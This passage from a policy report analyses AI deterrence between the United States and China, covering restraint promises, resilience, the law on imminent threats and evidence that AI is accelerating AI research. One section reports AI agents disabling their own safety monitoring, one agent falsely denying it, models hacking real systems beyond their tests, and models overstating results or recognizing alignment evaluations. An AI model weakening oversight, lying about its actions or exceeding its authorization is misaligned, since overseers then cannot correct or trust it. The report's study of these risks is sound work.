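Mazarr admits that promises alone would achieve little between governments that trust each other so little, but he sees them as a foundation for further confidence-building. A harder problem is that he wants the United States to stay at least level with China, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that the temptation to race is strongest when rivals are nearly equal. Parity and restraint are compatible if progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, because winning would then be worth less. If progress is sudden, both governments would be under great pressure to break their promises.

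### Whether a promise can bind a dominant state

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could make a more demanding promise credible to its rivals, that it would not crush them even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). The motive is self-interest, since a rival that expects to be crushed may attack first. The promise would also have to cover private companies' work. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat human champions at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

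A DSA would weaken such a promise in two ways. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. And the leaders who made the promise might leave office, or change their minds once dominance was within reach.

In the paper's simplest model, an aggressive state would gain *V* from crushing its rival and suffer a penalty *m* for breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, but American voters might forgive a broken promise to an adversary, and a dominant state would need other countries' goodwill less. Spending money in advance to show good faith would not help either, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from being left alone until it is dominant, so it would be willing to spend the same amount.

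The paper therefore looks for measures that would change what a dominant state could do, or make aggression more costly:

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow | The models would refuse to help crush another country | Developers cannot yet make models follow rules reliably, and owners could retrain them |
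| Giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action | Leaders would find it harder to attack quickly or secretly | Congress might approve, or the law might not cover a brief attack without soldiers |
| Keeping many American AI chips in another country, for remote use | The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise | A dominant state might take them back by force |
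| Building weapons that work only in defense | The United States could not use them for a first strike | Someone might deceive the sensors, and rivals would worry about other weapons |
| Automatically disabling key American assets after a first strike | Nobody would have to decide to impose the penalty | A false alarm could be disastrous, and new systems might lack the mechanism |

The United States could start on the first two measures soon. The others would require much more technical work, as well as a surrender of sovereignty that, according to the paper, the country is very unlikely to accept today. Some steps could even cause alarm. If the Pentagon announced new limits on weapons designed by AI, for example, rivals might conclude that such weapons were close.

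Guarantees built into AI systems could also make loss of control more likely. To bind later systems, each generation of AI would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits, even if its operators insisted. But people need to be able to change an AI system's goals if they turn out to be wrong. A system designed to resist its owners for the sake of foreign governments might be harder to correct in other ways.

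So a promise probably couldn't bind a state that already had a DSA and wanted to use it. But a rival has to decide whether to attack before anyone has a DSA, while the outcome is still uncertain, and an imperfect promise could affect that decision. If the rival thinks being crushed would be five times as bad as a preventive war, it will attack only if it sees more than a 20 percent chance of being crushed. If it sees a 50 percent chance that the United States will gain a DSA, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use it to crush the rival, the combined chance is 30 percent and the rival attacks. A promise that lowered the 60 percent to 30 percent would bring the combined chance down to 15 percent, and the rival would wait.

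### Riding out the danger

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout to deter attacks rather than AI development. They trace much of the danger to a belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A country whose AI industry could survive an attack, and whose forces could counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, would have less to fear from coming second. Its leaders could wait for better evidence, and its rival would have less to gain from striking.

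Frelinger and Mueller draw inspiration from developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of that rivalry backward, because it relies on first strikes, whereas nuclear peace depended on making them futile. To make strikes on AI projects fail, he would disperse, conceal and defend AI infrastructure and keep backups. Outside the AI industry, he wants better protection for critical infrastructure, training for the public and plans for operating with damaged systems.

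There is also an economic argument for resilience. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes the race to develop AGI as one of five, alongside races to benefit militarily, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global AI market and to manage large-scale risk. Jackson treats the overall competition as a marathon in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gained 100 from AI but lost 50 to such incidents would finish behind one that gained 80 and lost 10. This argument gives governments a reason to invest in resilience even if they doubt that superintelligence is coming, and they can begin without a rival's consent.

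But resilience works best against harms a society can recover from. Backup systems may be enough after a cyberattack, but they would probably not help much against an uncontrolled superintelligence. Because Rideout would not slow AI development, it leaves most of the risk of losing control in place.

### Why hardening conflicts with MAIM

Rideout would protect the same facilities that MAIM needs states to leave exposed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how this could go wrong. AI systems might find and fix software flaws so quickly that cyberattacks stopped working, while better surveillance made covert sabotage too difficult. A state that still wanted to stop a rival's AI project would then have lost its milder options and could threaten only a missile strike. If it wrongly believed that a data center was being used to train a dangerous system, it might launch one and risk nuclear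 war.

Supporters of Rideout could answer that enough dispersal and defense would make missile strikes pointless too. That may be true once the work is finished, but the work would take years, and for much of that time projects might be safe from hackers but still exposed to missiles. The danger would be smaller if both countries strengthened their defenses at a similar pace and told each other what they were doing.

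Concealment also causes problems for the other alternatives to a standing threat. Treaty inspectors want AI chips in declared facilities, where they can count them, and a country that hides its backups may appear to be hiding a secret project. Mazarr asks the United States to be more transparent with China and also to conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, and it will be hard to do both at once. Protection against spies can conflict with protection against missiles. Katzke and Futerman point out that extreme secrecy tends to concentrate work in a few places, where a single attack would do more damage.

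Governments would have to make these choices long before an emergency. If both superpowers dispersed and defended their data centers, neither could quickly stop a project in the other's territory that was about to go wrong, even if the other government had lost control of it and wanted help.

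## Whether anyone could know that the danger is imminent

Emergency deterrence and a treaty that allows force as a last resort both require someone to judge that an AI project is about to become dangerous. International law has long had a concept of imminent threats, meaning those too urgent to wait for, but lawyers developed it for soldiers and ships. A government would have to decide whether the concept covers a data center, and then whether its own evidence was good enough.

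### What the law requires

The traditional test of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States, seized the boat, and set it on fire. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." The response also had to be proportionate.

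The UN Charter of 1945 looks stricter. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs." Some lawyers read this literally, to mean that a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others think the older right to forestall an imminent attack survived the Charter. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general took the second view in 2004, but added that a state facing a more distant threat must go to the Security Council.

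The Charter also forbids threats of force, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government therefore can't avoid the legal problem by saying it only wants to deter.

Some lawyers replace Webster's test of how soon an attack will come with a "last window of opportunity" test. It allows a state to act once an adversary has clearly committed itself to an attack and further delay would leave the state unable to defend itself, even if the attack is weeks away. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes this approach.

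This test suits MAIM better than Webster's does, because the last chance to stop an AI project may come well before the finished system harms anyone. But it also requires the adversary to have committed itself to attack. A company training a model has not done that, and even a government that hopes to dominate its rivals may not have decided how.

Loss of control fits self-defense even less well, because nobody is planning an attack. The legal plea of necessity is a closer match. It can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril." In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that even a distant peril could be imminent if it was certain enough to happen. The court rejected Hungary's plea, partly because the environmental damage that Hungary feared was too uncertain.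 This test depends more on how certain a danger is than on when it will arrive, which helps when the timing is unknown. However, necessity cannot excuse aggression, so at most it might cover milder interference with a project, not a missile strike.

A state that claims self-defense has to prove its facts. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected the United States' claim that its attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s had been self-defense. The United States had blamed Iran for laying a mine that damaged an American warship, and the judges called the evidence for this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive."

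Present law is a poor basis for attacking an AI project. Yudkowsky offers Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor as a precedent, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned that strike. A reactor that might produce material for bombs is also closer to a weapon than a data center is. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that norms will change once governments understand superintelligence. Until then, a government that attacked would probably have to defend the attack as morally right even though it was illegal.

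### The ethics of acting first

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) allows a state to strike first when an enemy clearly intends to do harm, is actively preparing to do it, and will become much more dangerous if the state waits. An AI project could easily meet the last condition, but its developers usually won't intend harm. Preparation is harder to judge, because a company building a dangerous system buys the same chips and hires the same people as one building a useful product.

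One objection to preventive war is that its victims have not yet done anything to lose their right not to be attacked. Data center technicians are not soldiers, and many of them may be running services for hospitals or banks. The philosopher David Luban developed another objection after the invasion of Iraq. If every state may attack a rival that is becoming dangerous, every state has to fear being attacked under the same rule. The United States and China each see the other's AI as a growing threat, so a rule that justified one in attacking would often justify the other too.

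Defenders of preventive force reply that waiting can turn a small war into a large or hopeless one. They can also argue that people may endanger others without meaning to. Someone who carelessly stores explosives beside a neighbor's house may wish the neighbor well, but the neighbor can still be entitled to stop them. This is the best moral argument for acting against a project that might escape control, because it applies even if the builders mean no harm. But it holds only if the danger is real, and those threatened should normally try talking to the builders first.

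In 2004, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed that a state wanting to use preventive force should first present its evidence to other states, and afterward accept an impartial review, with penalties if its claims had been false. This would suit AI in one respect, because much of the disagreement is about evidence. But governments would be reluctant to reveal how they had learned about a secret project, and might think they had no time to present their evidence first.

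Most of these arguments depend on how likely and how close the danger is. Someone who accepts the explosives argument still needs to know whether AI development poses a comparable danger.

### Whether AI can already do AI research

Intelligence recursion could lead to either danger, so the most useful warning would be evidence that AI can do AI research without people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026.

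Models did worse when the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Earlier that month, after its staff had spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR's main measurement was 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible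 for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling might be more alarming than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has four steps:

1. A model's abilities depend on better methods and on more computing power. If only the methods are speeding up, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
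2. Better methods depend in turn on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor. Finding methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labor.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the boost from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. After several months it may need to be about tenfold.
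4. If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost, close to the figure in the third step. But workers are poor judges of their own speed, and the square root in the second step is an assumption. If experiments mattered more than labor, AI would have to multiply labor further to double progress, and the extra labor would do less to speed up later progress. The fourth step is the weakest, because it assumes that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, will become the bottleneck.

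In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) bases the skeptical case on OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that extrapolations from METR's tasks overstate the length of real work tasks that models can manage at an 80 percent success rate, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. This is a serious objection to using time horizons to forecast what AI can do in an office. It is less relevant to Anthropic, which has not published comparable data.

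The most direct test of whether AI can do independent research comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. The models also overstated their findings in their write-ups, so a government should be wary of any AI system's own account of its progress. In a similar experiment by Prime Intellect, an AI company, agents spent days trying to train a small language model in fewer steps. The best agents did far better than the rest, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

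These results conflict less than they seem to, because AI can make researchers much faster at writing code and running experiments while people still choose which ideas to try. Hendrycks and Khoja do not count this as intelligence recursion. On that view, Epoch AI's test is evidence that the models it used had not reached the red line, while METR's assessment is evidence that one company is moving toward it quickly. But Epoch AI tested only one invention, and a company's unreleased models may be better than the ones outsiders can test.

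None of this shows when the danger would arrive. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) that charts of AI progress lack a meaningful vertical axis. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, so a small rise in score might reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. Measurements can also disagree. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (December 2026) describes an attempt by METR researchers to explain why OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text show a sudden acceleration while two broader indexes of ability do not.

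Forecasters have had trouble too. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess was that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra called the January forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the original guess, though METR had changed the tasks by then. The 12-hour estimate also had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. A government using these estimates to judge whether a danger was weeks away could be off by most of a year.

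### Whether control is slipping

Other evidence comes from AI systems acting without authorization. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

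These cases are worrying because an AI system that escaped control would probably have to weaken the monitoring of its behavior and hide having done so. They fall well short of loss of control, because OpenAI discovered the behavior, described it and then changed its safeguards. The number of cases is a poor measure of the trend, since it depends on how hard a company looks and how much it chooses to publish.

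A developer can take months to discover what its own models have done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' real systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records. That search missed some records, and Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

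A misconfigured test is a partial excuse. There was less excuse in a later case, in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave an Anthropic model internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's usual cyber safeguards were switched off for these runs.

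In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

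This is reassuring about July 2026 but much less so about later dates. If the main protection is the models' limited ability, it weakens with each more capable model, and nobody may notice when it stops being enough. The review was also brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict on an earlier Anthropic model. It agreed that the risk of the model automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Among other problems, the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no."

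Tests may also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that these could change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, studied 19 tests of alignment and 36 of ability, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test gives its developer false reassurance, and this may be most common in the models that would be most dangerous.

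The evidence therefore supports serious concern, but it doesn't establish that a catastrophe is weeks or months away. It doesn't establish the opposite either.

### What a rival could see

All of this evidence comes from companies that chose to publish it or to let evaluators in. A foreign government would normally know less. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. So even a spy who stole all the evidence might not learn how close Anthropic was to automating its research.

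Public statements can lag behind what a company knows. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put the factor just below two and said it might plausibly be higher. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra read the same policy and thought it already had. If a company and people who study it closely can disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold, a rival abroad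 has little chance of determining this.

Published models can also give a misleading picture of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include the company's unreleased models.

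Jason Ross Arnold set out the general problem for AI Frontiers in August 2025. Arnold accepts much of the reasoning behind MAIM but doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough to make it work, for four reasons:

- **Proxies:** Governments can count chips and data centers, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data.
- **Speed:** A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival's intelligence agencies understood what had happened.
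- **Dispersal:** Many companies work on advanced AI, often at several sites, and agencies would have to follow all of them.
- **Espionage:** Spying to check on a project looks much like spying to copy it, so the attempt to see clearly could itself worsen the conflict.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had built R1 with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required, and senior US officials said they were surprised. R1 was not enough for a country to dominate the world, but it suggests that an agency watching only for giant data centers could miss an important advance.

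Arnold also thinks the United States and China would differ in how well they could monitor each other. American companies are easier to spy on because they have weak security and work in an open society. Chinese laboratories are harder to penetrate, though many publish their models. A state that feared sabotage would have another reason to understate its progress and spread false information, perhaps with the help of AI.

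*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists five methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: satellite and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Most of these are good for finding a large undeclared data center but reveal much less about what its chips are doing, which a government would need to know to tell whether a rival had crossed a red line at intelligence recursion. A whistleblower could reveal this, but an agency cannot count on having one. Agreed inspections would also reveal more, but they would not be available to a government facing an emergency without a treaty.

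Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would endanger any race, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, because a government with no deterrence policy might still panic at worrying signs. But a standing threat commits leaders to a specific response to those signs, so they must act on ambiguous evidence or appear to be bluffing. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side reasons that the other will attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, and so decides to attack first. Better communication could slow this spiral, but it would not reveal whether either side was close to superintelligence.

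Rendall and colleagues give another reason the two sides might interpret the same facts differently. AI is harder to count than missiles, and they call existing measures of its abilities imprecise and "frequently off target." In a crisis, leaders would have to use these measures under time pressure while sorting through large amounts of AI-generated data.

### A confident warning that was wrong

Governments have acted on mistaken warnings about weapons before. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The United States invaded five months later. American investigators then found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program, and a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

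Several of the mistakes could easily recur with AI. Most of the agencies thought Iraq was buying aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, although specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary rockets. In Arnold's similar example of a false alarm, a government sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is rushing to build superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service.

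The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Iraq had made false claims like this more believable by obstructing inspectors for years, partly to hide its weakness from Iran. An AI company that keeps secrets from its competitors would look equally suspicious to an analyst who already expected the worst.

The agencies were also trying to avoid repeating a recent error. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear program had been much further along than Western intelligence believed. Missing that serious danger helped cause the serious false alarm about Iraq roughly a decade later. Agencies assessing AI could overcorrect in the same way after another surprise like DeepSeek.

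More information helps only if leaders are still willing to change their minds. Inspectors returned to Iraq before the invasion and found no active weapons programs, but Washington did not trust their findings.

### How much a single warning is worth

Even a good warning system would often be wrong when it warned of a rare danger. Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a rival's project is about to become dangerous. Its warning system detects 90 percent of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of harmless cases. If the system gives a warning, the chance that the danger is real is only about 16 percent.

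Suppose 20 out of 1,000 cases are dangerous, and a warning system detects 18 of them but also raises an alarm in 98 of the 980 harmless cases. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 16 percent, would be right. Although the system is accurate, most of its alarms would be false because harmless cases are so much more common.

In the earlier threshold example, a threat that added one percentage point to the risk of war needed a 4 percent chance of catastrophe to justify it, and one that added ten points needed a 40 percent chance. A single alarm would justify the first threat but not the second. Both thresholds are far below the level of proof that international judges have demanded from states claiming self-defense.

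Reducing false alarms makes warnings much more reliable than catching every danger does. If the system detected all 20 dangers instead of 18, its warnings would still be right only 17 percent of the time. If it still detected 18 but gave false alarms in 1 percent of harmless cases instead of 10, its warnings would be right 65 percent of the time. An agency blamed mainly for missed dangers will tend to improve detection rather than reduce false alarms.

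A government can also wait for a second or third warning. The table assumes that each source is as good as the first:

| What the government waits for | Real dangers it acts on, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Two independent alarms | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Three independent alarms | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| Two alarms that often share the same mistake | 16 | 49 | 25% |

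Independent sources are valuable because they are unlikely to make the same mistake. A defector's account, a sudden change in a data center's power use and a stolen set of test results might be nearly independent. In the last row, the second source repeats the first one's false alarms half the time, and most of the benefit disappears. Three agencies that had all relied on Curveball would have given little more assurance than one. Similarly, during the alarm over Anthropic in November 2026, Cotra, Mowshowitz and several news sites all described rapid acceleration, but they were mostly drawing on METR's assessment, so they should not count as separate warnings.

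Sources can also disagree. If one raises an alarm and an equally good independent source does not, the two cancel out and the chance of danger returns to 2 percent. Evidence about AI often conflicts in this way, with fast progress by one measure and little sign of it by another.

A government that waited for three independent alarms before acting would miss about a quarter of real dangers, and waiting for the second and third might use up the time in which it could act. A rival hiding its project could cause it to miss more by deceiving several sources at once. But acting on a single alarm is no safer. If the government checked every month, and each check had an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmless project would have a 72 percent chance of setting off at least one within a year.

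The 2 percent starting point is a guess, because there is no record of past superintelligence projects from which to calculate it. METR's and Epoch AI's findings could justify quite different numbers. A government that started at 20 percent would think the same single alarm had a 69 percent chance of being right. Officials in Washington and Beijing could therefore agree on every fact about a project and on the reliability of the warning, but still disagree about whether an emergency had begun.

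## Whether an AI lead would bring lasting dominance

Two governments can also read the same warning differently because they disagree about what a lead in AI would bring. If a country could turn a lead of a few months into permanent power over its rivals, those rivals would have reason to treat its getting close to superintelligence as an emergency, even if it could control the system. If the lead would bring only better products and somewhat better weapons, their main reason to threaten the project would be the risk that the country would lose control of the system.

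A lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) only if three things happen:

1. Automated research turns a small lead into a large one.
2. The leader uses the large lead to build new weapons, or an economy that dwarfs its rivals'.
3. The leader can then defeat a nuclear-armed rival before the rival catches up or finds a defense.

A government that gave each of the three steps an even chance, assuming the earlier steps had happened, would put the chance of a DSA at one in eight.

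### The superweapon argument

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage that a superintelligence could give its owner by inventing new weapons. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving their nuclear weapons usable. It might come from far better drones, or from a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overcome their nuclear weapons, perhaps by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or by stopping any missiles that survived a first strike. Only a strategic monopoly would amount to a DSA over a nuclear power.

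"Superintelligence Strategy" compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors who overthrew the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because tens of thousands of Indigenous allies and a smallpox epidemic also helped the Spanish win.

### How fast AI could improve itself

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they write, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

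A rough calculation suggests tenfold is a reasonable figure to test. The copies would do the work of a million people, about 200 times the technical staff that MIRI's drafters counted at the top AI companies. If progress in methods rises with the square root of labor, as Cotra assumed, methods would improve about 14 times as fast. Progress also depends on the supply of computing power, which would not speed up as much, so overall progress might be 7 to 14 times as fast.

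The square root is the most doubtful part. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In one version of the model, they could do so easily. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, researchers and computing power were both essential, so a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

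Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, looks at a different limit. Economists often model an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursion, with the equation

*dA/dt* = *kA*^*r*,

where *A* is the AI's capability, *k* is a constant, and *r* determines how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity on a particular date. Nobody expects that to happen literally, but some researchers think the curve could fit for a while.

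Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas each new system takes time to design and train, which he calls the generation time. Unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each generation. Suppose that AI takes over the work of making computers faster, that the first doubling of speed takes two years, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Speed would then become infinite at the end of the fourth year. But if no doubling can take less than three months, speed would be 32 times the starting level at that point and would rise 16-fold each year afterward.

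Sixteen-fold growth every year would still be extraordinary, and Ord does not find it reassuring. A steady tenfold speedup would be dangerous even without an explosion. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate as AI replaces human researchers, settle at a fast but steady rate, and then level off, perhaps well below the limits of intelligence. No one could tell from early measurements where growth would level off. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly warns that gains over a few generations of self-improvement do not imply sustained acceleration.

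The economist Robin Hanson is a long-standing skeptic who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008. He argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations spread across the economy, so one project is unlikely to improve faster than everyone else combined. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reviews objections from other critics, who expect diminishing returns or difficulty in judging whether a change is an improvement. Hanson's argument is less persuasive now that a few companies own most of the computing power, but it still explains why leaders in AI have found it hard to keep their discoveries to themselves.

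### How far ahead the United States is

American models are ahead of Chinese ones, but estimates of the gap range from about three to nine months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged in spring 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

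*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a smaller gap. On December 3, the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. Raschka adds that the real gap could be different because companies may have reached such scores earlier with models they kept private.

The same Chinese model looks much weaker on another index. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?"), reports that it scored 47, against 65 for the leading American model. It fell from fourth in the world to twelfth when the index adopted harder tests. By contrast, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, a record low. A percentage like this is hard to interpret because a small difference in test scores can reflect a large difference in ability.

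The gap is wider in some of the skills that matter most to an army. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the top downloadable model for hacking, also Chinese, trails by more than half a year. British and American government testers found an earlier Kimi model far behind on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, may explain the difference.

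China is further behind in computing power:

- Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates.
- China has around 11 percent, measured by electrical capacity, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.
- Smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This was roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 2 million altogether.
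- OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

If Beijing had pooled all of China's chips, a single Chinese project might have had about as much computing power as OpenAI did in 2025. But OpenAI's computing power quadrupled that year, and China also needs its chips for other work.

### What a lead of some months would mean

Suppose the leader automates its research and then progresses ten times as fast. A rival seven months behind, still progressing at the ordinary speed, takes seven months to reach the level at which the leader automated. In that time the leader makes 70 months' worth of ordinary progress, which puts it nearly six years ahead in ability.

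| Rival's lag at the start | Leader's advantage if research doubles in speed | Leader's advantage if research is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months of ordinary progress | 30 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 70 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 90 months |

The best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024. At that rate, a 70-month lead would equal about 82 points. That is roughly ten times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at around 8 points.

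However, once the rival has automated its own research, it still reaches each new level of capability seven months after the leader did. A faster race therefore lets the leader invent more before its rival catches up, but gives it no more time to build or use those inventions.

This calculation assumes that the leader speeds up all at once, that its rival later speeds up just as much, that nothing leaks, and that progress doesn't level off. Changing these assumptions can make a large difference:

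- **Gradual automation:** If both countries automate bit by bit, the rival is also speeding up while it catches up, so the gap grows less.
- **Theft:** After two months, the leader is 25 months ahead. If the rival then steals the leader's model and methods, the gap disappears. If a shortage of chips limits the rival to half the leader's speed, a new gap of 30 months opens within half a year.
- **A plateau:** If progress stops after 30 months' worth of improvement, the leader is never more than 34 months ahead, and the rival catches up completely in the tenth month.
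- **A pause for safety:** If the leader stops for four months before automating, it starts with a three-month lead and gets 30 months ahead instead of 70.

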